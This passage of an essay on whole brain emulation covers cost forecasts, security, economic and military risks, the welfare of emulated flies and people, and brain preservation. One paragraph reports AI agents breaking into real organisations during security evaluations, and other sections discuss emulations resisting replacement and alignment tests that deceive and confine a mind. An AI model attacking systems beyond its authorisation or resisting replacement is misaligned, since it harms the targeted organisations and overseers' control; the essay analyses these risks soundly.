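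The memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour for an emulation, against $200 for a skilled employee, can illustrate the difference. If computing costs halved every two years from 2026, an emulation would cost $1,250 an hour if it arrived in 2036 and about $20 if it arrived in 2048. If costs halved every three years, the 2048 figure would be about $250. Depending on the rate of progress, a 12-year delay could make emulations much cheaper than the skilled workers they might replace.

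Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored the same problem by generating 100,000 possible futures. The model draws random values for the computing power a brain requires, the project's hardware budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), the progress of computers, and the time that scanning and neuroscience take. Emulation arrives when the slowest of these is ready:

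T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Sandberg then calculated how many emulations $1 million would pay to run on that date, and he calls this number the overshoot. He chose $1 million because he thought an emulation costing about that much would compete with a living worker.

| Last technology to arrive | Share of futures | How emulation arrives | Emulations per $1 million on arrival |
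|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | With plenty of warning, after emulations of smaller animals | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Possibly in a sudden breakthrough, after years of apparent failure | Can be extremely large |
| Scanning | 8% | Possibly with a few brains serving as templates for many emulations | Can be extremely large |

In half of the futures the overshoot is below 1,000, but in the upper quarter it reaches several billion. The most extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough, and Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible they are.

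The model also complicates the advice to hurry. Emulation tends to arrive later in futures where hardware is the last requirement to be met, so an early arrival is not guaranteed to be gradual. A neuroscience breakthrough in 2050 might come when there is far more spare computing power than a hardware-limited project would have in 2080. It would be safest for scanning and neuroscience to be ready before the computers are. Schons thinks a lack of data, rather than computing power, is holding emulation back now. If he is right, emulation may arrive more abruptly.

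Sandberg warns readers to treat the predictions very cautiously, since most of the inputs are his own guesses. Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that the model makes computing costs fall to a fixed floor within a few decades. A later version includes a variant with no floor, which moves the median arrival date from 2064 to 2115 because the new curve follows the long-run trend in computing and misses the faster progress after 2000. In that variant, hardware generally arrives last and the overshoots are mild, so the forecast that many emulations will suddenly appear depends heavily on which curve the modeller fits to past computer prices. Eckersley thought that chips might stop improving before neuroscience was ready, in which case further delay would not make the emulations any faster.

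### Scanning brains before understanding them

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this prediction weaker than the one about timing and more dependent on the scenario.

If laboratories had already stored scans of many people by the time neuroscience had advanced enough to run them, all of those people could start running at about the same time, so no single person or group of copies would be the only one running. If the neuroscience were finished before the scanning technology, the first person scanned could become the template for a whole workforce or army, as in Sandberg's scanning-limited cases.

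But doing the research in an order that produced this variety would also make emulation more likely to arrive by surprise, because neuroscience would come last, and Sandberg considers its progress the hardest to predict. Stockpiling scans would also be extremely expensive, so the first few would probably belong to the governments or companies that could afford them.

### The argument for open research

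Eckersley and Sandberg think that making emulation technology open would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They found some arguments that the computers can be kept secure, so they tentatively recommended that researchers work towards emulation with open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

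The owners of a secret project could turn a short lead into a large population of copies before anyone else had one. Eckersley made a similar point about AI in May 2015, when he said that private development at large companies could concentrate power in a small group. Open methods would reduce this risk by letting many groups build emulations at about the same time. They would also give a thief the software needed to run a stolen scan, which matters much more if scans are easy to steal.

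Eckersley was more pessimistic about security in later interviews than in the article. In August 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that engineers would have to rebuild computer hardware from scratch to make it truly secure, though he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this. Attackers can learn secrets from a chip's timing, power use and radio emissions. Computers also contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody has rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks.

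Encryption alone does not solve the problem, because cloud servers usually decrypt data before processing it. An emulation on an ordinary server would therefore be exposed whenever it was running. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy in May that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage, but that in practice nobody does because such machines are less convenient.

Recent break-ins by AI agents also count against the hopeful case. METR, an AI-evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) described similar break-ins during misconfigured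 tests. These incidents show that automated attackers can already get into real systems, so the condition for safe openness does not hold today, although they do not prove that insecurity is unavoidable.

Even if users secured their computers perfectly, publishing the software would still help AI developers get the partial emulations described in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

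### An economy of copies

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world in which companies learn to scan people before anyone builds AGI. Emulated people, whom he calls ems, soon outnumber biological humans and do nearly all the work. He expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and the economy to double about every month.

Wages in this world fall because labour is easy to produce. An employer who can run another trained engineer for $20 an hour has no reason to pay anyone $200 an hour for the same work. If nothing limits copying, competition pushes pay down towards the cost of the hardware, for emulations and for any living people who compete with them. Education would give little protection, since every copy of a trained worker is already trained.

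Living people would then depend on what they owned. *Superintelligence 18*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says they would do quite well if they had some investments, kept most of their property and their population did not grow much. The writer thinks the risks to this arrangement are fairly small. But it would do little for people who own almost nothing except their ability to work. It also depends on property rights being secure, which Eckersley and Sandberg treat as the open question.

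Competition could also change the emulations. Eckersley worried about selection for efficiency, which might produce a world of "all work and no play", and about selection for aggression. Emulations that copied themselves as much as possible might come to own everything without violence, simply by spending more of their income on copies than their rivals did. Unlike the superorganisms in Shulman's 2010 paper, they would not need to sacrifice themselves for a group.

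Emulations might resist being replaced by newer models, a problem Shulman discussed in a 2008 post summarised by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*. Slightly better models would keep outcompeting older ones, whose owners could then "evict" them from their hardware. The older emulations would have a strong reason to resist, and if they were also faster, smarter and more united than biological humans, they could be very dangerous.

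### Arms races and first strikes

Emulated soldiers would change what the side using them stands to lose in a war. A commander could restore a lost pilot from a saved file, with all their training, and could send thousands of copies of the same trusted officer on different missions. Emulated soldiers could also operate drones or break into enemy computers from a data centre.

Eckersley feared that rival groups of emulations would have a reason to attack first and that the fighting might escalate unexpectedly. Attacking first would be tempting because a lead could grow quickly. If each side could double its number of copies every week, a side that started four weeks earlier would have 16 times as many. The weaker side would do better to attack in the first week than in the fourth, and the stronger side would know this, so a war could start even if neither side wanted one.

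Inspectors might also find an emulated army hard to count. Once each copy needed only a few chips, thousands could run in an ordinary commercial data centre, and the owner could delete them before a visit. The first emulations would be easier to detect because they would need many chips and a lot of electricity. This gives governments another reason to want emulation to arrive early, while it is still expensive, since they could agree on inspections before emulations became easy to hide.

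Emulation may develop without an arms race. In a 2013 article cited by 80,000 Hours, Eth and his colleagues expected moderate cooperation, but they considered whether the culture would be cooperative or competitive to be one of the two most uncertain factors in emulation's future.

Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considered a fast transition to emulations. With abundant computing power, their population could grow very quickly, and they could work faster than humans and design more capable successors. He thought this would be less frightening if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to humanity. But loyalty to the existing order is reassuring only if that order deserves it, since a dictator would also want loyal emulations.

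### Rulers who never die

Dictatorships often weaken when the ruler dies and others compete to take over. An emulated ruler would not have to age or die, which is why 80,000 Hours fears that digital people could lock in their values and make totalitarian rule last.

Such a ruler could also use copies of himself or of a few loyal supporters to replace the generals and police who might otherwise refuse his orders. If he noticed he was becoming more tolerant, he could restore himself from a saved copy. His followers could do the same to him if they preferred the younger version.

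Better computer security would reduce most of the dangers that Eckersley and Sandberg describe, but it could make this one worse, because a data centre that kept out thieves would also keep out rebels. The outcome would depend largely on whether power was already widely shared when computers became secure, which is another reason to care who gets the first emulations.

The argument does not show that such a regime would last. The ruler would still need electricity, replacement chips and control of the territory around the machines, and his copies might quarrel.

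### Whether ordinary AI would come first

Most of these dangers can arise without copying a brain. An AI model is already a file that its owner can duplicate, pause and run at high speed, and that a thief can steal. AI models are also far cheaper to run than the memo predicts emulations will be. Companies that want cheap digital workers and states that want digital soldiers are therefore likely to use AI. Hanson's scenario avoids competition from AI by assuming that emulation arrives before AGI.

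AI could also keep a dictatorship in power after its founder's death. A regime could train AI systems to enforce the founder's wishes and watch for officials who departed from them, which might bring about much of what 80,000 Hours fears without emulation. With emulation, the ruler could also continue to govern personally, and attackers could steal and coerce copies of particular people.

The objection is convincing as a forecast of which technology will first replace workers or start an arms race, but it does not make emulation safe. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explicitly sets aside any further harms that emulation might cause during or after the rise of superintelligent AI. According to the forum thread on Eckersley and Sandberg's article, a highly capable AI in that period could probably hack or enslave an emulated human easily. Emulations that came after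 AGI would also run on much faster hardware than today's. Unless AI had by then made computers much easier to defend, emulations would arrive under the conditions that Eckersley and Sandberg considered most dangerous.

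## Suffering and rights of emulated animals and people

Scientists will probably emulate animals before they attempt a human, so if software can suffer, the first victims would be emulated worms, flies and mice. Replacing living laboratory animals with virtual ones, as some people hope to do, would not reduce suffering if the copies suffered as much as the originals. The total harm could even grow, because software is easy to duplicate.

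### Treating a copied mouse like a mouse

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, called the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. Part of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about real animals. Jeremy Bentham thought that animals matter because they can suffer. Immanuel Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly, but that cruelty to them is still wrong because of what it does to people. Sandberg, quoted in Inverse, summarized such theories as treating duties towards animals as "merely indirect duties towards humanity". Tormenting an emulated mouse could therefore be wrong on Kant's view even if the mouse felt nothing, whereas on Bentham's view it matters only if the mouse can feel.

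Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so he recommends erring on the side of caution. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his paper's rule that people should assume any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. For example, if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, the rule treats pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail as cruel too.

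To follow the rule, he suggests that researchers either give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave the pain systems out of the model. Leaving them out would make the emulation less accurate, because a mouse that felt no pain would not protect an injured paw and would behave differently in many experiments. A virtual painkiller could be temporary and free of a drug's side effects. But researchers would have to know which brain activity to block, and the mouse could not report whether it still felt pain.

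The rule also gives an emulated animal no more protection than the real animal gets. Laws on animal experiments rarely cover insects, so a laboratory could treat an emulated fly as badly as it treats real flies and still comply. In the forum thread *Ethics of brain emulation*, one reader of Sandberg's draft raised a related objection, that it was odd to worry about laboratory animals while farmers raise billions of animals in poor conditions. Another reader could not take seriously a paper on suffering in software that never defined suffering. A third replied that Sandberg had admitted this gap when he wrote that nobody yet has a good understanding of what suffering is.

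Sandberg does not think every program deserves this caution. He told Live Science that he once switched off his computer, realised he was deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he crushed by walking across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about. He did not say how complex. Size alone may be a poor guide, because CyberChild, an older model that worried him, had only 21 neurons in each region but linked many regions into something resembling a whole organism.

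### Three views of whether an emulation could feel

Functionalists think a mind depends on what its parts do and how they affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. On this view, an emulation that reproduces the right processes feels what the original would feel. Supporters of mind uploading usually hold some version of functionalism.

Others think that feeling depends on biology, such as the chemistry that keeps a body alive. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. On this view, a perfect emulation could act as if it were in pain without feeling anything.

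Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a property of physical systems. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much the causes and effects within a whole system exceed those of its parts taken separately, and it depends on the hardware rather than the program it runs. The theory's supporters argue that conventional chips have very little Φ, even when running a detailed model of a brain, because their components influence one another in the wrong pattern. Neuromorphic hardware, with physical parts wired like neurons, might have much more. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, describes a similar disagreement over whether copying the brain's computations is enough or an emulation needs the brain's own causal interactions.

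These views give different answers about a fly model with fixed synapses, such as the 2024 one.

| View | Could an emulation on an ordinary computer feel? | Does it matter that the synapses are fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Yes, if it reproduces the right processes | Yes, if feeling depends on learning |
| Biological | No, because nothing in the computer is alive | No |
| Integrated information theory | Hardly at all, whatever the program | No, because a fixed network can still have a high Φ on suitable hardware |

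Functionalists therefore have the most reason to worry about a fly model, but they would first have to decide whether real flies feel anything. If flies do, functionalists would then have to decide how much of the relevant processing the model keeps. Animals may have evolved pain partly because it teaches them what to avoid, and a model that cannot learn would not benefit from that. But people who cannot form lasting memories still feel pain, so being unable to learn does not rule out feeling, though any distress would end with the activity that caused it. A functionalist might consider the model's lack of hormones and hunger more important than its lack of memory.

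### The male fly map and its games

On 3 September 2026, Google announced that scientists had mapped a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, 2026). The Janelia Research Campus led the work, with Google and the University of Cambridge among its partners. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), the team had released the data on 8 June, and the paper describing them appeared in *Cell* on the day of the announcement. The map covers 166,691 neurons and about 124 million synapses. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that control movement.

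Anyone can download the map. Within three days, the software engineer Alex Wormuth had connected a model built from it to the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. His program, Doomfly, converts each frame into signals for 3,335 neurons that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour. It then reads the activity of other neurons as commands to turn, move or shoot.

People were troubled that, when the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, called PPL101, as a punishment. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that this changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to a neuron in the mushroom body, the memory centre where real flies form conditioned responses. Wormuth gave one small circuit an update rule, so Doomfly is not a completely fixed network. He warns that there is no proof the model is learning to survive, and an earlier version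 failed tests of conditioning.

Other programmers made the model play *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, and *Super Mario 64*, in which it repeatedly ran into a wall. Wormuth also gave a fly model $100 to trade bitcoin. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) reports that a profit activates 15 reward neurons and a loss activates two that respond to unpleasant stimuli. After a day, the fly had made a dollar. According to Geekweek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty*, another developer added a fear mechanism. Somebody who felt sorry for the flies built them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

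Headlines encouraged the idea that a fly was trapped in a computer. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) compared one project to the television series *Black Mirror*, in which people torment digital copies of one another. A Reddit user suggested that the programmers were torturing a virtual fly. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* denied that any conscious fly was suffering, but pointed out that people given a digital copy of a small nervous system had sent it into battle and punished it when it lost, rather than putting it in a garden.

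### Why nobody uploaded a fly

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault answered these worries on 14 September in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault 2026). He states flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious.

In his technical argument, he first points out that a connectome lacks information such as the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers have to borrow, guess or fit these values, as they did for the 2024 model.

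Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find also fail to show a complete path from the senses through the brain to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said it had trained too heavily on a single song and could not play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Some programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and others adjusted the connectome itself with standard machine-learning methods. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) had claimed that the games confirm the map is useful in practice, but they are weak evidence of that if a trained controller does most of the playing.

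Mineault's points are very strong evidence that nobody has uploaded a fly. They are weaker evidence that these programs feel nothing, because a bad copy of a fly might still feel something. Ruling that out also requires a view about what feeling requires, and experts disagree about that. But his argument removes most of the reason to suspect that the programs feel something. People had sympathised with a fly that seemed to see, try and fail, but in many of these programs the fly's wiring contributes little to that behaviour.

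### What a cautious reader could reply

Sandberg's rule does not strictly apply to these programs, because it covers emulations and they are not detailed enough to count as emulations. But a cautious person could reply that nobody knows which missing details matter. If feeling does not depend on strength, timing or hormones, a crude model might already have enough detail to feel. The punishment signal in Doomfly would then be the most worrying part, because it stimulates the same kinds of neurons that help real flies learn what to avoid.

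Suppose people run 10,000 copies of a fly model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a model feels as much as a living fly. The expected harm of mistreating the copies equals that of mistreating ten living flies, although in reality either all the copies feel something or none does. Ten is a tiny number compared with the millions of flies that scientists have bred and used. The same odds would be much harder to accept for 10,000 emulated mice, and intolerable for 10,000 emulated people.

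In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) makes a cautious case for respecting a copied fly. The case doesn't depend on the fly being sentient, and he thinks it probably isn't. He treats sentience as a matter of degree, and thinks the wiring pattern captures something essential about an animal that is closer to a human than a rock is. He also sees a small chance that future sentient software will descend from models like the copied fly. He asks how people who show no respect for a copied fly would treat a copied cat or baby.

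Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop. He eats meat, accepts animal testing, and considers the fly an easy case in which progress outweighs the possible harm. He wants people to begin practising respect and gratitude in small ways, which would take little effort but do little for an animal in pain. A programmer could do more, with almost no extra effort, by leaving out punishment signals that serve no scientific purpose, as Sandberg's advice about pain systems would suggest.

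### Speed, pausing and deletion

Human emulations would raise the same doubts about whether they can feel, but the stakes would be higher because a person can dread the future, resent confinement and understand a betrayal. Running them at high speed could also make a mistake much worse. If an operator left an emulated person in distress for a weekend, or about 60 hours, the person would endure almost seven years of it at 1,000 times human speed. At five times human speed, which the 2026 memo describes as feasible for early emulations, they would endure twelve and a half days. An emergency stop that depends on a human noticing the problem would therefore be less useful for faster emulations.

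Running slowly could also harm an emulated person. An emulation at a hundredth of normal speed would experience about ten weeks while its family lived through twenty years. Sandberg has raised the possibility, discussed in Gizmodo, of "time-rate rights" that would let an emulation insist on running in real time so that it could take part in the outside world. Honouring this right would be expensive for the first emulations.

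A paused emulation feels nothing, but whoever controls the pause also controls whether the person ever wakes up. If nobody restarts the program, storing the file has the same effect on the person as deleting it. BioEdge therefore asks whether emulations could demand a right to run from time to time.

Deleting an emulation is harder to judge than a human death. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad partly because it may involve suffering and always puts an irreversible end to someone's experience and identity. An emulation could die only partially. If an accident destroys it and its operator restores a backup, it loses whatever happened since the backup was made, which could be a day of memories or ten years of life, including every relationship formed in that time. Two copies that separated an hour ago are nearly the same person, but after a decade apart they are not, and the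 survival of one would be little comfort to the other. A rule that allows deletion whenever another copy exists would ignore this difference.

### Consent and faulty copies

A volunteer might agree to be copied so that scientists can run a painful experiment on the copy and then delete it. The copy would remember agreeing, but it would suffer the pain while the original volunteer went home. Under ordinary research ethics, participants can withdraw at any time, and a copy would need the same right for its consent to mean much.

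Operators could also get around a refusal by restarting the copy and asking again. If small differences in mood or wording give a 1% chance of agreement each time, the chance that at least one of 100 restarts agrees is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The operator could then keep that version and show its genuine signed consent form, which would conceal the earlier refusals. Sandberg leaves open whether emulations may volunteer for lethal experiments. Current standards forbid lethal self-experimentation, but he notes that views on acceptable risk have changed before.

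Early emulations may not be able to consent to anything. Sandberg warned that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged people whom their makers would have a duty to look after. He argued that if it is wrong to end the life of a living patient in a particular condition, it is also wrong to switch off an emulated patient in the same condition. A project might then accumulate patients who need a lot of computing, have no realistic chance of a cure and contribute nothing to better emulations. At the memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, each would cost about $350 million a year to run continuously.

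Damaged copies of patients could be stored until better technology is available. This would at least stop any suffering, but Sandberg is unsure whether it would be right to store them while scientists try to make a better version. Storage would also give a project an incentive to pause its failures and forget them. A prudent project would decide how to care for damaged copies, and set aside the money, before its first attempt.

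### Legal status

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* gives an argument for granting some artificial minds rights. Two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. Some possible artificial minds would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. A faithful human emulation is perhaps the clearest candidate, because it would have the same memories, attachments and fears as a living person.

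The argument leaves open which differences between a brain and its emulation are relevant. Somebody who thinks feeling requires living tissue will say the missing tissue is one. Sandberg thinks people should give emulations the benefit of the doubt. If he is wrong, society would spend money on software that feels nothing and share political power with it. Siding with the sceptics would mean enslaving people if the sceptics are wrong. That mistake looks much worse, at least for basic protections such as freedom from torture.

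Other rights are complicated by the fact that emulations, unlike living people, can be copied. Sandberg lists some of the problems. If a person signs a contract and then makes a copy, it is unclear whether the contract binds both. The person's spouse might be married to both or to only one. A court would have to decide whether every copy was guilty of a crime committed before the copying, and whether each copy got an equal share of the original's property. Inactive backups might have a claim to it too. Copies could also be called as witnesses against each other, and they would be unusually well informed.

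Voting is particularly difficult. If each copy had a vote, a rich emulation could make 1,000 copies of itself the day before an election. If copies had to share one vote, people who had lived separate lives for 20 years would have less say than their neighbours because they began as copies. Lawmakers could delay a new copy's right to vote or limit copying, but both would restrict freedoms that emulations might feel entitled to. None of these difficulties justifies letting an owner hurt or delete a copy, so lawmakers could protect copies from abuse long before they settled who may vote.

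Ownership is a more immediate problem, because whoever holds the file of a person's mind could turn out to own that person. Webb noted that one fly game requires users to supply their own copy of *Super Mario 64*, because Nintendo owns it, while anyone can download the fly's wiring for free. This is uncontroversial for a fly, but the law would need to treat a human scan quite differently.

Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that protecting conscious emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. This seems right, because an emulation's operator could read its thoughts, alter its memories or delete it without leaving a body. Even a decent operator would protect it only until the company changed hands. Emulated people could complain to an inspector if they had a way to reach one, but emulated animals would need somebody to complain for them.

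### When safety measures wrong the emulation

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the steps people would take to make a mind safe could seriously wrong it. Their example is Emma, an imaginary human emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in 2080. Emma begins as an average of thousands of brain scans and is barely coherent. After several million years' worth of processing, she is in a state resembling a dream or psychosis. Another million or so years of trial and error produce a mind with at least the abilities of a normal adult. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, which makes Emma's starting point more plausible.

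OpenMind then has to check that Emma will not turn against humanity. Each measure has a plausible safety purpose.

| What OpenMind does | Why | How it wrongs Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces her that she has escaped, and watches what she does | She might behave well only when she knows it is a test | Deception and surveillance |
| Erases her memories and adjusts her mind after a bad choice | To remove dangerous goals | Brainwashing |
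| Puts her through betrayal, exclusion and bereavement | To see whether her values survive hardship | Suffering |
| Deletes unsuccessful versions | To keep only those that are safe | Destruction |
| Keeps her in a sealed virtual world | To prevent her escape | Confinement |
| Limits her ability to improve herself or reflect on her values | To keep her under control | Stunting |

Bradley and Saad add that OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her for its own purposes, making her work without pay or free consent, and giving her no say in the rules that govern her, which brings their list to ten wrongs. They suspect there may be others that no human could experience or even imagine, because Emma's mind developed so differently from ours.

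OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not exist without the testing. It could also give her a great deal of pleasure to make up for the pain. Bradley and Saad doubt that a company would pay for this, since most people buy cheap meat rather than pay more for meat from animals that lived well. They also argue that a benefit does not cancel a wrong. Helping a colleague get a pay rise, for example, does not justify punching her later. Pleasure given to the final Emma also does nothing for the earlier versions that the company deleted.

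The company might instead plead self-defence, because an untested Emma could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and that OpenMind created the danger itself. Their answer is persuasive if the company could have chosen not to build her, but less so if a rival is about to release an untested emulation, since somebody would then have to choose between wronging Emma and endangering many other people. But companies nearly always believe that a rival is close behind, so any of them could use this excuse.

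The story assumes that Emma is conscious, and Bradley and Saad do not offer it as a prediction. OpenMind gets through 10 million years of Emma's experience in under two years, about a million times faster than the memo considers feasible for an early emulation. But the wrongs do not depend on that speed. Salamon's controlled arrangement, in which operators repeatedly test and restart an emulated person, already involves several of them. This creates a dilemma for people who propose emulation as a route to safe AI. Running these tests may mean treating a colleague as a laboratory animal, but skipping them risks missing faults and changes of character that could make the copy dangerous.

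Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should wait until they have solved these ethical problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. They also think now is a good time to discuss emulations, because no useful ones are imminent and nobody yet has a financial reason to discount their interests.

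### Whether to restrict research on consciousness

One proposal from a web forum would restrict some of the science of consciousness. Its author reasons that a reliable detector of consciousness would require a detailed understanding of how consciousness works. Once scientists published that understanding, others could use it to build conscious software, copy it easily and make it suffer on an enormous scale. The author wants governments and researchers to monitor some work in neuroscience, possibly including connectomics, and withhold dangerous results. They would treat this work as "dual-use research of concern", a label for legitimate science that others could use to cause serious harm.

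The forum author gives only a 2% chance that anyone will ever create artificial consciousness, and less than 1% that digital computers will be conscious within 50 years. These are personal guesses, and the case depends on the size of the possible suffering rather than its likelihood. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who thinks he knows how to make a conscious machine, has suggested a milder course: switch the machine off, patent the method, give the patent to a non-profit and ask experts whether to switch it on again. He defends publishing his ideas by arguing that somebody else would work them out anyway, which the forum author considers a poor excuse.

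A critic on the same forum replied that some measures might delay conscious AI, but that preventing it forever looks infeasible because scientific knowledge tends to spread and accumulate. The critic thought AI systems will eventually be in charge, so the better aim is to make sure they treat one another well.

Restricting work on a theory of consciousness could also backfire for emulation. If the 2008 roadmap is right that researchers can copy a brain without understanding it, they could create a suffering mind without any such theory. The restriction would then not prevent these emulations, and it would remove the best chance of telling which of them needed help.

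Sandberg thinks reasoning alone will not settle whether software can suffer, and that scientists may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. But a faithful copy of a person would say yes whether or not it felt anything, because the original would have said yes. Functionalists, biological theorists and supporters of integrated information theory would all expect that answer. A surprising answer would be more informative, for example if the copy said it remembered what pain was like but no longer felt it. Even then, its makers would have to work out whether they had learned something about consciousness or had made a faulty copy.

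## Risks to the person scanned, and how a copy could be tested

No one can scan a human brain in enough detail for an emulation without destroying it. Functional MRI leaves the brain intact but blurs anything smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre, while imaging synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Microscopes can pick out single cells in living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre.

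A project would therefore have only one chance to scan each person. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, and different receptor proteins look the same under them. Expansion microscopy can label up to about 20 kinds of protein over repeated rounds of staining, but the team has to choose which ones. If a 21st kind turned out to control how quickly certain synapses strengthen, the team would probably learn this only when the emulation began to behave strangely, and by then the tissue would be gone. Nor could the team rescan a region that came out blurred. They could fill the gap with typical values from other brains, but that part of the copy would then be based on other people.

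### Storing a brain until somebody can scan it

Some people hope to reduce this risk by preserving brains now and scanning them much later, after scientists have practised on animals and learned which molecules matter. But storage can also cause irreversible damage.

Cryonics companies have cooled bodies and heads for decades in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. They replace the blood with cryoprotectants, chemicals that stop ice from forming. These draw water out of the brain and shrink it so much that it is hard to tell whether anyone could still trace the wiring. The aldehyde fixatives that neuroscientists use lock tissue in place almost at once but do not preserve it for a century. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Aurelia Song describes how she combined the two methods while working at the company 21st Century Medicine. Technicians pump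 fixative through the blood vessels, add cryoprotectant slowly once the tissue can withstand it, and cool the brain until it becomes a glassy solid. The fixative makes it impossible to revive the tissue, so someone would have to read the brain's structure and rebuild the person from it, most likely as an emulation.

The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation to find out whether any preservation method met the standards of connectomics. Its *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010) offered $100,000 to the first team to preserve a whole human brain for more than 100 years with every synaptic connection "intact and traceable", meaning that somebody studying electron-microscope images can follow each synapse back to the neurons that form it. The foundation awarded the money for animal brains instead. The new method won the small-mammal prize with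 a rabbit brain (Prisco, 2016, *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won*) and the large-mammal prize with a pig brain in March 2018.

Hayworth watched the pig brain being rewarmed from −135°C and took samples away to image. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* come mainly from one roughly random spot in each of four slices. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary connectomics samples. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to prevent tracing. The released image volumes total less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, based on their stated dimensions, so the verdict on the whole brain is an inference from tiny samples. The judges also assessed only the brain's structure and had no way to check whether the pig's memories were still there.

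### Nectome and MIT

Song co-founded Nectome to develop the method into a service. In March 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* described Nectome's plan to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump the fixative into them while they were alive and under general anaesthetic. Twenty-five people had paid a refundable $10,000 to join a waiting list, including Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI.

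Hayworth said he would probably choose the method himself if he were dying, but feared the company could appear to be enticing people to kill themselves. He thought asking for deposits might already have crossed a line. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, objected to the whole idea, calling it arrogant to burden future generations with stored brains. In Genetic Literacy Project's *MIT Media Lab halts relationship with startup Nectome* (2018), Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute warned that MIT had lent the company credibility and made it more likely that people would kill themselves to donate their brains.

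Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT had a share of a federal research grant to Nectome and was trying to combine the company's chemistry with expansion microscopy to study mouse brains. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that MIT had ended the arrangement by early April. The MIT Media Lab gave two scientific reasons. First, nobody knows which molecules a brain must keep to retain its memories, so nobody can say whether a preservation method is good enough. Second, nobody can measure consciousness directly, so nobody could tell whether a simulated brain felt anything.

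Nectome responds to the first point in *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, which estimates that a single synapse contains about two million proteins and argues that almost all of them remain after fixing. If the method keeps nearly everything, the company does not need to know which molecules matter. But a preserved protein is useful only if a later scanner can identify it, and Song acknowledges that individual proteins cannot be told apart in her own electron-microscope images.

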